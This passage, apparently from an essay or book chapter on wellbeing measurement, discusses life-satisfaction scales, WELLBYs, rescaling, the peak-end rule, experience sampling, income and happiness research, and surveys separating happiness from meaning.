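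These three assumptions matter for governments that use life satisfaction to compare policies. Their unit is the WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), which is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, note that UK Treasury guidance has encouraged officials since 2021 to assess the costs and benefits of policies by their effects on life satisfaction. An official who adds up WELLBYs assumes that a point is worth the same at 3 as at 7, in one person as in another, and at the end of a programme as at the beginning.

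Suppose two programmes cost the same. Over a year, the first raises 100 people from 3 to 4, producing 100 WELLBYs, and the second raises 120 people from 7 to 8, producing 120. The second looks better. But if the step from 3 to 4 is one and a half times as big as the step from 7 to 8, the first does as much good as raising 150 people from 7 to 8. Both programmes help people whatever numbers are assigned to the answers, but an official who can fund only one needs to know which helps more.

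WELLBYs are still useful when the difference between programmes is large. A programme that produces five times as many WELLBYs as its rival for the same money will probably stay ahead under any plausible relabelling, and Kaiser and Lepinteur have published software that calculates how much such ratios can vary. But officials should not let a 20% margin decide between programmes for very different groups of people. The same caution applies to anyone who looks up how much satisfaction people gain from an extra $60,000 and how much they lose from sleeping less, then subtracts one from the other.

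### Whether different people use the same scale

The case for trusting comparisons between people rests partly on a theory of how they interpret the question. A scale from 0 to 10 comes with little explanation, and respondents can't agree with each other on how to use it. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, compares their position to a puzzle set by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two strangers have to meet in New York without agreeing on a time or place. The most common answer among Schelling's students was noon at Grand Central Station. The station was no better a meeting place than others, but each person could expect the other to think of it.

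Respondents who want the researcher to understand them also have to guess how other people will use the scale. Plant thinks the obvious guess is that the steps are equal, as they are on the scales people use for height, weight and money. Other people would be unlikely to guess that each step was double the one before. Plant suggests that people set the ends of the scale at the happiest and unhappiest that anyone actually gets. If 10 meant the greatest happiness that is logically possible, everyone's answers would fall in a tiny part of the scale, and if it meant an ordinary good day, nobody could report a better one. Individuals will misjudge the real limits, but Plant expects their errors to balance out over a large group.

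Plant gives several kinds of evidence that each step on a happiness scale represents the same change in feeling. In a study by Oswald, people's ratings of their own height rose in a nearly straight line with their measured height. When Bernard van Praag asked people to place labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a line from 1 to 1,000, they spaced them roughly evenly. When Krueger and Schkade asked people about their feelings twice, the two answers differed by about as much among happy people as among unhappy ones. If each step were twice as big as the last, the feelings of someone who answered 8 would have to vary 32 times as widely as those of someone who answered 3, which is hard to believe.

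Plant's argument is weaker for the ends of the scale. The ladder question, for example, describes the top as the best possible life "for you", which invites people to think of their own prospects instead of everyone's. Plant acknowledges that people might set the ends at their personal best and worst, in which case their answers would not be comparable. Fabian and colleagues also found that many of their interviewees do not use the top of the scale, so an 8 from one of them may mean the same as a 10 from someone who does.

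A direct test needs questions with the same correct answer for everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, call these calibration questions. They asked 3,358 Americans online to rate, from 0 to 100, the darkness of a circle, the curvature of a line and the size of a region on a made-up map. Since everyone saw the same circle, someone who rated it 70 when most people rated it 60 probably tends to give high numbers. Other calibration questions described a situation, such as having a good or bad memory, and asked people to rate it as if it were their own.

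People who gave high numbers to the shapes also tended to give high numbers to their own wellbeing. The correlation was only .12, but the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with how someone's life is going, so even a weak correlation suggests that habits of using scales affect the answers. The correlation for the described situations was .39, which is harder to interpret. The researchers told respondents to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same, so happier people may have been rating happier situations.

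Two numbers were enough to describe how most people used the response scales: how far they shifted their answers up or down compared with the average respondent, and how far they spread them out. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all the questions, and the rest was specific to particular topics. Correcting for the common part barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. The anxiety results changed more because respondents differed more in how they used the scale near the average answer for anxiety than near the average answer for life satisfaction.

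The correction had a larger effect on estimates of inequality. When Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues removed both random error and differences in scale use, the estimated variation in wellbeing between people fell by more than half. Much of the gap between a neighbour who answers 9 and one who answers 5 may therefore come from how they answer questions. This is a reason not to envy someone for a higher score, but most comparisons of life satisfaction between large groups still hold.

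Calibration with circles can't detect someone who is strict only when rating life satisfaction. It also assumes that people would rank lives in the same order, which Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues admit may be false for so broad a question. A person who cares mainly about family and one who cares mainly about work might rank two lives in opposite orders, and shifting or spreading their answers would not make them equivalent.

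### Adaptation and rescaling

The third assumption is that people don't change how they use the scale over time. This matters most when people's circumstances change but their scores don't. One possible explanation is adaptation, in which satisfaction returns towards its earlier level as people get used to their new circumstances. Another is rescaling, in which people are more or less satisfied than before but give the same number because they now mean something different by it.

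Prati and Senik express the difference with two formulas. Let *c* be a person's circumstances, *a* their aspirations, *h* how satisfied they really are, and *f* their reporting function.

Adaptation: score = *f*(*h*(*c*, *a*))

Rescaling: score = *f*(*h*(*c*), *a*)

In the first formula, rising aspirations make people harder to satisfy. In the second, they don't change how satisfied people are, but they lead people to give the same level of satisfaction a lower score. If income and aspirations rise together, both formulas can produce a constant score of 7, so we can't tell from the scores alone which formula is correct.

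The best-known evidence for adaptation is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman of lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents. The study did not follow anyone over time, so it could not show that both groups returned to their old level of happiness, although people often cite it for that claim. The winners did not rate themselves significantly happier than a comparison group, but the accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy. Prati and Senik quote the study's conclusion that the victims' results were "less supportive of adaptation level theory". The victims' ratings were still above the midpoint of the scale, and higher than many people would have guessed.

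In a 2008 study, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found that people adapt to disability only partially. Some of that recovery might be rescaling. According to Prati and Senik, one study found that people with spinal cord injuries used a quality-of-life scale quite differently over the five years after the accident, and another found substantial rescaling when it compared their ratings of life before and after the accident. If a person's idea of a 10 changes from climbing mountains to living at home without pain, a return to 7 does not prove that they are as satisfied as before.

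Rescaling can also hide improvements. One study compared the winners and losers of another kind of lottery, for permission to move to New Zealand. The winners' real incomes rose considerably, and they said they were better off than before they moved, but they did not report higher wellbeing than the losers. The researchers attributed this to rescaling. Adaptation could also explain the unchanged scores, but anyone who favors that explanation would still have to account for why the migrants thought their position had improved.

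Fabian (2022), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, models how rescaling, which he calls "scale norming", happens. People who say their lives are improving may still give the same answer every year, because the scale has a top and they keep changing what the numbers below it stand for. Sceptics reply that these people may be misremembering the past, so Fabian designed two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, to make memory errors an unconvincing explanation. He still found evidence of rescaling. Later interviews suggested that major shocks can change what the points on the scale mean.

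Many people also notice the change. When Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed over five years, 42% said it was higher, 20% said it was lower and 38% said it was about the same. These answers make it hard to argue that everyone's scale is fixed, but they don't show how much it changes. A higher idea of the best possible life could also make someone less satisfied with their own life, which would be adaptation.

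### Correcting scores with recalled ratings

Prati and Senik propose a way to estimate how much people's use of the scale has changed. Each year, a survey asks people how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were at the time of the previous survey. Both answers use today's scale. If the average was 7 last year but people now rate last year as a 6, one explanation is that people have become stricter by a point, so last year's 7 is equivalent to today's 6.

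Prati and Senik applied the method to American ladder ratings from 1959 to 2008. The average rating in 1959 was 6.58, but in 1964 respondents rated their lives five years earlier at only 5.92. People also tend to recall the past as slightly worse than they rated it at the time, an error Prati and Senik estimate at 0.12 points. Correcting for this gives 6.04, which is 0.54 below the 1959 average. If the whole scale had moved up by this amount, the 1964 average of 6.81 would be equivalent to 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

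Repeating this calculation up to 2008 shows a steep rise in satisfaction, although the reported ratings stayed nearly flat. If the whole scale moved up, real satisfaction about doubled. If the bottom of the scale stayed in place and the top moved up, the 2008 average would be 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about two and a half times the starting average. Income per person almost tripled over the same period. On this reading the Easterlin paradox disappears, because economic growth did make Americans more satisfied, but they also came to give the same level of satisfaction a lower rating.

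Corrected scores can also be lower than the originals. Average reported satisfaction in France was unusually high in 2020, the year of the Covid lockdowns, but the corrected average fell. Ukrainians gave about the same ratings in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but their corrected ratings fell by almost two points. It seems more plausible that Ukrainians lowered their idea of a good life than that they stayed as satisfied as before, though war also changes who is still there to interview.

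All of this depends on how people rate the past. Easterlin suggested that they remember having less money and work out how they would feel about that now, with the aspirations they have acquired since, instead of recalling how satisfied they were. If so, adaptation predicts low ratings of the past, and it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of rescaling, as the correction does. Prati and Senik accept that their method can't exclude this. Their corrected line assumes that all the discrepancy beyond memory error comes from rescaling, and they think the true trend probably lies between that line and the flat one.

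Much also depends on the figure of 0.12 for memory error. Prati and Senik obtained it by asking Americans to recall their ratings from two weeks earlier, too short a time for their scales to have changed much, and they assume that the error is the same after five years. In support, they found that people's mistakes about their past income were about the same on average after two years as after one. But people may believe that life generally gets better, which could distort their memory of past feelings more than of past income. The two-week error was over 0.4 in South African data, so it also varies between samples.

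A small mistake in this figure would add up, because the calculation for 1959 to 2008 applies the correction nine times. If the real error were 0.6, the highest value Prati and Senik tried, the upward movement of the scale would shrink from about 5.6 points to about 1.3. Satisfaction would still have risen, but by much less.

Prati and Senik also checked whether corrected scores fit other evidence better than ordinary ones. Among 990 people in Britain, the corrected change over a year correlated at .53 to .60 with a direct answer about whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier, compared with .34 for the ordinary change. This support is weaker than it seems because, if the whole scale moves, the corrected change is just the current rating minus the recalled one, apart from the allowance for memory error. People gave both ratings in the same survey as the direct answer, so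 a mistaken belief that the past year had gone well would affect both the corrected change and the direct answer. More persuasively, corrected changes in German data from the 1980s predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year better than ordinary changes did.

In the same German data, becoming unemployed lowered ordinary satisfaction by 0.84 points and corrected satisfaction by only 0.50 or 0.74, depending on how the scale is assumed to have moved. If people lower their standards after such a misfortune, the corrected drop should be the larger one. After a new disability, both the ordinary and corrected changes were small and mostly indistinguishable from zero. People may take longer than a year to rescale, or may do so mainly after injuries as severe as those in the spinal cord studies. For the birth of a child, by contrast, the correction turns an apparent loss into a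 gain.

Adaptation and rescaling can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the person rated their life 7 in the job with more sleep and still rates it 7 after a year in the $140,000 job. If they have adapted to the money, it no longer makes them more satisfied, and they could reasonably go back to the old job for the sleep. If having richer colleagues has made them rate their life more strictly, they are more satisfied than they were, and going back would be a mistake.

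Someone who has changed jobs could rate the old one on today's scale, but the answer would depend on their memory of it. It would be better to write descriptions, before changing jobs, of a month that deserves a 5 and one that deserves a 7, and to rate the same descriptions again a year later. If the month that used to get a 7 now gets a 5, faulty memory is not the reason, but the person would still need to judge whether such a month would satisfy them less than it used to, or whether they would enjoy it just as much and give it a lower number.

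## Real-time records of feeling compared with remembered and overall judgements

Rating an old job on today's scale depends on memory, and so do most survey answers about feelings. Someone who says how happy they were yesterday or over the past month has to recall that time and sum it up. Psychologists have two methods that rely less on memory.

In experience sampling, people report their feelings at random moments in ordinary life. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a phone app to collect 1.7 million such reports from 33,391 employed American adults. The app contacted participants at random times, normally three a day, between when they said they usually woke up and went to bed. Each time, it asked "How do you feel right now?", and they answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good".

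The typical participant in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) answered 72% of the prompts. The missed prompts may not have come at typical moments, since few people pick up their phone during an argument or a swim. Capra and Kniesner (2025) add in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* that the method rarely captures uncommon activities and is expensive to use with large representative samples.

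The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues developed the day reconstruction method as a cheaper alternative to experience sampling. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast, the journey to work and a meeting. For each one they write down when it began and ended, what they were doing, who they were with and how they felt. They still have to rely on memory, but they recall only one day, one episode at a time. Capra and Kniesner report that the results match those of experience sampling well, even in details such as how tiredness changes over the day.

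### Happiness as feeling summed over time

Kahneman wanted these records for more than accuracy. He proposed defining a person's happiness over a period as the sum of how they felt at each moment in it, which is close to Bentham's definition. With a reconstructed day, the calculation is

total = (feeling in episode 1 × its length) + (feeling in episode 2 × its length) + …

Suppose a person rates their feelings from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral. An hour of commuting at −2, eight hours of work at +1 and two hours with friends at +4 give a total of (1 × −2) + (8 × 1) + (2 × 4) = 14. Calculating this total doesn't require the person to judge the day as a whole.

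Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) defend adding up momentary feelings with the example of a course of painful daily injections. If every injection hurts equally, someone who has nine suffers two injections' worth of pain more than someone who has seven. They think any sensible measure must at least obey a rule they call temporal monotonicity, under which adding moments of misery makes an experience worse and adding moments of pleasure makes it better.

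Adding up someone's feelings can favour a different choice from averaging them. Because of the shorter nights, the person is awake for 18 hours a day in the $140,000 job and 16.5 in the job with more sleep. If they feel +2.8 on average in the better-paid job and +3 in the other, the better-paid job has the lower average but the higher total, 50.4 against 49.5. The ranking by total depends on where neutral is. If the feeling they call +1 is really neutral, every rating should be a point lower, and the totals become 32.4 for the better-paid job and 33 for the job with more sleep. People who total their feelings therefore need to know which moments are better than nothing, while people who average them only need to know which are better than others.

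### The peak-end rule

People don't seem to judge a past experience by adding up its moments. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which participants judged series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They thought the series 2-5-8 was much worse than 2-5-8-4, although the second contains all the discomfort of the first and five minutes more. The worst and final ratings together accounted for 94% of the variation in judgements, and duration added only 3%.

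The peak-end rule is the hypothesis that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end. They also tend to give little weight to how long it lasted, which is called duration neglect. Fredrickson and Kahneman found the same pattern when people watched short films, some pleasant (penguins playing) and some horrible (an amputation). Making a film three times as long had no separate effect on how people rated it afterwards.

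Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether this could lead people to choose more pain. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two (69%) chose the longer one.

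The students also recorded their discomfort throughout on a meter from 0 to 14. Their discomfort averaged about 8.4 after a minute in both trials and fell by 2.65 points during the longer trial's extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly, as the peak-end rule predicts. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial, so recording the pain does not explain the result.

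Kahneman and colleagues call this choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had already spent 60 seconds in the cold water would refuse a dry towel to stay in for another 30. On average, the students wrongly believed that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, so they were not knowingly accepting extra pain for the sake of a better memory. They judged duration more accurately, and 17 of the 32 correctly said that the longer trial had lasted longer, but this had little influence on their choice.

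### Colonoscopies

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, was a more serious test. In an early study, patients reported their pain every minute during procedures lasting 4 to 69 minutes. The length of the procedure had no significant effect on how bad they later said it had been.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, followed this with a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which added a period of milder discomfort. The patients didn't know which group they were in. Those with the gentler ending reported less pain in the last three minutes (1.7 out of 10 against 2.5) and afterwards rated the whole procedure slightly less uncomfortable (4.4 against 4.9).

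The trial mainly tested whether a better memory would make patients more willing to return. Over about five years, 53% of the group with the gentler ending had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history, their reasons for having the procedure and what the doctors found. The effect on memory is therefore much better supported than the effect on behaviour.

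The trial also doesn't show that patients remembered more pain as less, because total pain was nearly equal in the two groups. The extra period lengthened the average procedure by less than a minute, and average pain happened to be slightly lower in the group that had it. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the gentler ending and 99 for the usual one.

The results support duration neglect better than a strict peak-end rule. Patients' ratings correlated more strongly with the average pain over the whole procedure (.56) than with the worst pain (.44) or the final pain (.33), and only weakly with duration (.10). Patients apparently remembered fairly well how intense the pain had been, but took little account of how long it had lasted.

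### Which episode to choose

Suppose a procedure lasts eight minutes, with pain that averages 5 and ends at its peak of 8. Total pain is 8 × 5 = 40, and the peak-end score is (8 + 8)/2 = 8. If the doctor added four minutes of pain at 3, the total would rise to 40 + 12 = 52, but the peak-end score would fall to (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5. If the peak-end rule is right, a patient who has been through both versions will remember the longer one as milder and ask for it next time.

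The case for the shorter procedure is that it spares the patient four minutes of pain without losing any benefit. A patient who could stop after eight minutes would have no reason to continue. If they later prefer the longer version because they think it hurt less overall, they are mistaken, and correcting the mistake should change their choice.

One argument for the longer procedure is that a patient who remembers a procedure as awful may dread the next one for weeks, or avoid it and miss the chance to catch a cancer early. Someone who wants to minimise total suffering can count these effects too, and should accept the extra 12 units of pain if they prevent more than 12 units later. The cold-water experiment had no such benefit, because the students would soon have forgotten it.

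A more radical argument is that the patient's own verdict should decide, even if it has no further effects. Kahneman and colleagues saw a problem here for informed consent. Few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet those who had experienced both versions would generally prefer the longer one, and people usually give more authority to a choice based on experience. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, examines the moral problem for doctors, who may be able to make an episode seem less bad by causing more pain.

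A patient's judgement deserves little weight when it depends on a false belief about which procedure hurt more. Sumner's requirement that people be informed would rule it out. The judgement is harder to dismiss if the patient has seen both pain records, understands the totals and still prefers an experience that ends calmly. The shorter procedure is the better choice unless the patient has such a preference or the longer one is likely to affect later care.

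These experiments studied experiences that lasted minutes, and people may not remember years in a job the same way. If they do, a miserable final month could spoil the memory of several good years, and someone deciding whether to go back to that kind of work would do better to look at notes they made at the time.

### Income, feelings and the ladder

The two kinds of measure can also give different results for how much money matters. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents placed their lives on Cantril's ladder and answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness during a lot of the previous day.

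Ladder ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of household income, so each doubling of income went with the same gain, whether from $40,000 to $80,000 or from $80,000 to $160,000. Reported feelings improved in the same way up to about $75,000 a year, but no further above that level. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that a high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness. They warned that they had compared people with different stable incomes, and that the result did not imply that someone on $100,000 would be indifferent to a raise.

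Factors other than income were also related differently to feelings and ladder ratings. Spending the previous day alone was about seven times as strongly related to positive feelings as a roughly fourfold difference in income was, but only three quarters as strongly related to ladder ratings. College graduates gave clearly higher ladder ratings than people without a degree but reported almost the same feelings. The contrast for time alone arises partly because the survey asked about time alone and feelings on the same day, while the ladder covers much more than that day.

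Killingsworth's phone reports showed no such plateau. Average feelings rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Killingsworth suggested that the yes-or-no questions had hidden the improvement at higher incomes. Most people, even those with low incomes, said yes when asked about positive feelings, and someone who has said yes can't report feeling better. On the continuous phone scale, only 5.5% of answers were at the top.

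Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter. They suspected that the plateau existed only among unhappy people. To test this, they ranked the participants at each income from least to most happy and compared people at the same position in the ranking across incomes. At the position 15% of the way up, happiness rose with income until about $100,000 and then stayed nearly flat. In the middle of the ranking, it kept rising at about the same rate, and near the top it rose faster above $100,000. These differences roughly cancelled out, which is why Killingsworth had found a straight line for the average.

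Killingsworth and colleagues explain the earlier plateau by comparing the Gallup questions to a dementia test. Nearly all healthy people pass such a test, so it can show who is ill but not which healthy people are sharper. Similarly, the Gallup questions could detect unhappiness but not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Kahneman therefore accepted that the 2010 paper had overstated the plateau by applying it to everyone. Deaton did not take part in the reanalysis.

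### Disputes about the reanalysis

The claim about unhappy people is less secure than the explanation of the Gallup result. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that the reanalysis compares happiness rankings at different incomes rather than following the same people. Someone among the least happy people earning $60,000 might not be among the least happy if they earned $200,000, because money solves some people's problems better than others'. The reanalysis also did not account for other differences between rich and poor people, so it can't show that income caused the differences in feeling.

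Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint paper took its $100,000 threshold from the 2010 results instead of estimating it from the phone data. It also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, the evidence for flattening among the least happy was weak.

Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, searched the same data for the best-fitting income threshold and found it at around $200,000. Above that, higher income was not associated with better feelings among either happy or unhappy people. But only about 9% of participants had incomes that high, and the analysis placed them in just three income groups. Bennedsen's model also allows the sudden jump that Arslan criticises. The data are good evidence that average feelings keep improving with income well past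 $75,000, but what happens beyond $200,000 remains uncertain.

More recent work on very high incomes mostly concerns overall judgements. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), Killingsworth found that millionaires and billionaires were significantly more satisfied with their lives than people earning more than $500,000 a year, but this doesn't settle the question about feelings. Lagidze (2026), in *In a 92-country survey of nearly 54,000 people, well-being kept rising*, reports another study that found no clear point at which more money stopped helping, although each step up brought a smaller gain.

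Lotteries give better evidence of cause and effect, because chance decides who wins. *We tend to think money can't buy lasting life satisfaction* (James, 2026) describes a study that followed Swedish winners for up to two decades. Large prizes produced a lasting rise in life satisfaction but had a much weaker effect on day-to-day mood. So even without a plateau, money seems to improve people's opinion of their lives more than how they feel. In Killingsworth's data too, income correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (.17) than with momentary feeling (.09).

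### What the income studies imply for the two jobs

A correlation of .09 is small. Killingsworth and colleagues report that typical happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. On the logarithmic pattern, a household moving from $80,000 to $140,000 would gain about one point, even if income caused the whole difference.

This result is compatible with the striking graphs in such studies because averaging within groups removes the large differences between individuals. *The Price of Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024), for example, reports correlations of .98 to .99 between income and the average happiness of each income group.

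The Gallup figures allow a rough comparison between extra income and poor health. In Kahneman and Deaton's analysis, a headache was about four times as strongly related to feelings as a fourfold difference in income. The rise from $80,000 to $140,000 is about 40% of a fourfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so its effect on feelings would be about a tenth the size of a headache's. If short nights gave the person one extra headache every ten days, the improvement in feeling would be cancelled. On the ladder, a headache mattered less than the fourfold difference in income, and extra headaches would have to occur about every other day to cancel the gain.

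The comparison treats correlations as effects, and people who had a headache yesterday probably have other health problems that lower their ratings. Still, it shows that the choice between the two measures can matter even when both improve with income. Someone who goes by feelings should turn down the $140,000 if they expect the odd hours to make them even slightly unwell, whereas someone who goes by the ladder could accept it even if they expected to be a good deal more unwell.

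Killingsworth's data also suggest that the person should consider how the job affects their control over their life. Sense of control statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and momentary feeling. Higher earners were also more likely to say they had too little time, and the link would have been stronger if they had not been. A well-paid job whose hours someone else decides might therefore bring less benefit than its income usually would.

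### Kahneman's change of mind

Kahneman had treated experienced happiness as real happiness and remembered happiness as a distorted record of it. By 2018 he no longer thought that people were trying to get the most experienced happiness. In interviews that year he said that people want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, which can lead to very different choices.

By changing his view, Kahneman gives up an important part of the case for summing feelings. If people care more about the story of their lives than about their average mood, someone who accepts a worse mood for a career they are proud of is not necessarily making a mistake, and a government that maximised momentary happiness would be pursuing something its citizens had not chosen. If Kahneman is right about what people want, his new view gives desire theorists something close to a reason to prefer life satisfaction as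 a measure.

Kahneman's own studies show that people can misjudge which of two episodes hurt more, and he did not concede that overall judgements are accurate records of experience. He also continued to think that feelings were worth measuring. In a 2023 paper, he, Killingsworth and Mellers called experience sampling the gold standard for emotional wellbeing.

A defender of experienced happiness can reply, as hedonists do about the experience machine, that wanting something doesn't make it good for us. Most of the students in the cold-water experiment wanted the longer trial, and Kahneman called that a mistake. Perhaps people who sacrifice years of good moods for a satisfying life story are making the same mistake on a larger scale. They spend only a few minutes a week judging their lives, so they may be giving up a lot of enjoyment for a small improvement in those judgements.

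The comparison works for some choices but not others. The students were wrong about which trial had hurt more, but a runner who trains for a marathon through a wet winter may know exactly how unpleasant each run will be, record it on their phone and still sign up again the next year. To call that a mistake, the defender has to argue that only feelings matter, which the memory experiments can't establish. But if the runner remembers the training as mostly enjoyable and the phone records show that it was mostly miserable, the defender has a good reason to ask them to look at the records before signing up again.

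The case for relying on real-time records of feeling is strongest for suffering. Kahneman and Deaton observed in 2010 that fewer people would object to a policy of reducing misery than to one of making happy people happier, and the same priority is plausible for an individual. Someone who is proud of a $140,000 job and rates their life an 8 might reasonably ignore a slightly lower average mood. But if they record distress on their phone most evenings, the 8 is not a good reason to stay in the job.

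## Surveys and cohort studies of happiness, meaning and purpose

People who stay in a stressful job they are proud of often say that it gives their life meaning. Mood ratings collected by phone can't show whether they feel this. A separate rating of meaning is useful only if people's ratings of meaning and happiness sometimes differ. Surveys can show how often they do, and which circumstances go with a high rating for one but not the other.

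### A survey that separated happiness from meaning

*Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 397 American adults online three times over a month. About two thirds were women and nearly half were parents. Three statements measured happiness, such as "In general I consider myself happy," and three with almost the same wording measured meaning, such as "In general I consider my life to be meaningful." Respondents decided for themselves what "happy" and "meaningful" meant. The two scores correlated at .63 in one survey and .70 in another, so people who call themselves happy usually find their lives meaningful too.

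Baumeister and colleagues were interested in the exceptions. They compared the scores with dozens of other answers using partial correlations, which estimate how closely an answer is related to happiness among people who find their lives equally meaningful, or to meaning among people who are equally happy. Some of the results were:

| Answer | Happiness, holding meaning constant | Meaning, holding happiness constant |
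|---|---|---|
| My life is easy | .35 | .00 |
| I am healthy | .31 | .04 |
| I can buy the things I want | .38 | −.11 |
| I think about the past | −.32 | .08 |
| I have had a lot of stress | −.47 | .18 |
| Many bad things have happened to me | −.38 | .18 |
| I am a giver | −.17 | .32 |
| I try to help people in need | −.06 | .23 |

Baumeister and colleagues conclude that happiness comes from getting what one wants and needs and is mostly about the present, while meaning comes from doing things for others, expressing who one is, and connecting the present with the past and future. When they asked whether each of 37 activities "reflects me", the answers for 25 activities were related to meaning, all positively, but only two were positively related to happiness. They describe an unhappy but meaningful life as full of worry, stress and argument, and a happy but meaningless one as carefree and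 rather selfish.

These descriptions rely on partial correlations, which are easy to misread. Helping people in need is a good example. Its ordinary correlation was .11 with happiness and .24 with meaning, so people who said they helped others were slightly happier than people who didn't. If *h* stands for happiness, *m* for meaning and *x* for helping, the partial correlation between helping and happiness is

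(*r*<sub>xh</sub> − *r*<sub>xm</sub> × *r*<sub>hm</sub>) ÷ √((1 − *r*<sub>xm</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>hm</sub>²))

Holding meaning constant, the correlation between helping others and happiness is (.11 − .24 × .63) ÷ .75, or about −.05, where .63 is the correlation between happiness and meaning. This matches the published −.06 apart from rounding. The correlation turns negative because helpers were less happy than one would expect from how meaningful they found their lives. That comparison is of little use to someone deciding whether to volunteer, because if helping others makes people happier by making life feel more meaningful, holding meaning constant removes that effect. Baumeister and colleagues recognise that helping may work this way.

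Running the formula backwards also recovers the ordinary correlations that the article leaves out. Stress had a correlation of about −.47 with happiness and −.17 with meaning, so the more stressed people in the survey found their lives slightly less meaningful than other people did. They found them more meaningful only in comparison with people who were equally unhappy. Time spent worrying had an ordinary correlation with meaning of about −.05, which is close to zero. Baumeister and colleagues go beyond their data when they write that people with very meaningful lives worry more and have more stress than others. Good health had an ordinary correlation with meaning of about .29, although it looks irrelevant to meaning in the table.

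Partial correlations also magnify the effect of random error. If happiness and meaning correlate at .65, happiness accounts for .65², or 42%, of the variation in meaning, leaving 58%. If the meaning score has a reliability of .8, random error makes up 20% of the original variation, or about a third of what is left. Answers to the three meaning statements were almost perfectly consistent within one survey, but scores a month apart correlated at only .76, so a reliability of about .8 is realistic for measuring lasting differences. Error in the happiness score also means that holding the score constant doesn't fully hold happiness constant.

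Baumeister and colleagues call their results tentative because they calculated many correlations, some of which would look significant by chance. The safest conclusion is that health, money and an easy life were more closely related to happiness than to meaning, while helping others was more closely related to meaning. The survey gives no reason to expect that making life harder would make it more meaningful.

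### Whether there are two kinds of wellbeing or one

Psychologists have also disagreed about whether questionnaires on happiness and on living well measure different things. In a 2001 review, Ryan and Deci divided the field into hedonic and eudaimonic approaches. Researchers usually measure eudaimonic wellbeing with Ryff's six scales. In *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*, Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021) argue that the two kinds of wellbeing are related but distinct.

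*Optimizing Well-Being* (Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff, 2002) studied 3,032 Americans aged 25 to 74. The respondents rated their lives from 0 to 10, reported their feelings over the past month and answered three questions from each of Ryff's scales of psychological wellbeing. The life ratings and feelings measured hedonic wellbeing, and Ryff's scales measured eudaimonic wellbeing. The two totals correlated at .59. A model with two related factors fitted the answers clearly better than a model with a single underlying factor.

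Two factors can fit the data better than one and still be nearly identical, so researchers also report a latent correlation, which estimates how closely the factors would be related if the questionnaires contained no random error. A rough version is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the data of Keyes and colleagues, purpose correlated with life satisfaction at only .21, but the short purpose scale had a reliability of .37. If the satisfaction rating had a reliability of .7, the corrected correlation would be .21 ÷ √(.37 × .7), or about .41. The latent correlation between the overall hedonic and eudaimonic factors in the two-factor model was .84.

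Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King questioned the value of distinguishing hedonic from eudaimonic wellbeing in 2008, and later studies have supported the critics with higher correlations. Goodman, Disabato, Kashdan and colleagues (2017, *Measuring well-being*) gave 517 American adults questionnaires on subjective wellbeing and on PERMA, Martin Seligman's model of flourishing, which comprises positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The latent correlation between the two was .98, and both were related to 24 character strengths, such as kindness and curiosity, in almost the same way. Goodman and colleagues also cite a study by Disabato of 7,617 people in seven world regions, which found latent correlations above .90 between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing in every region.

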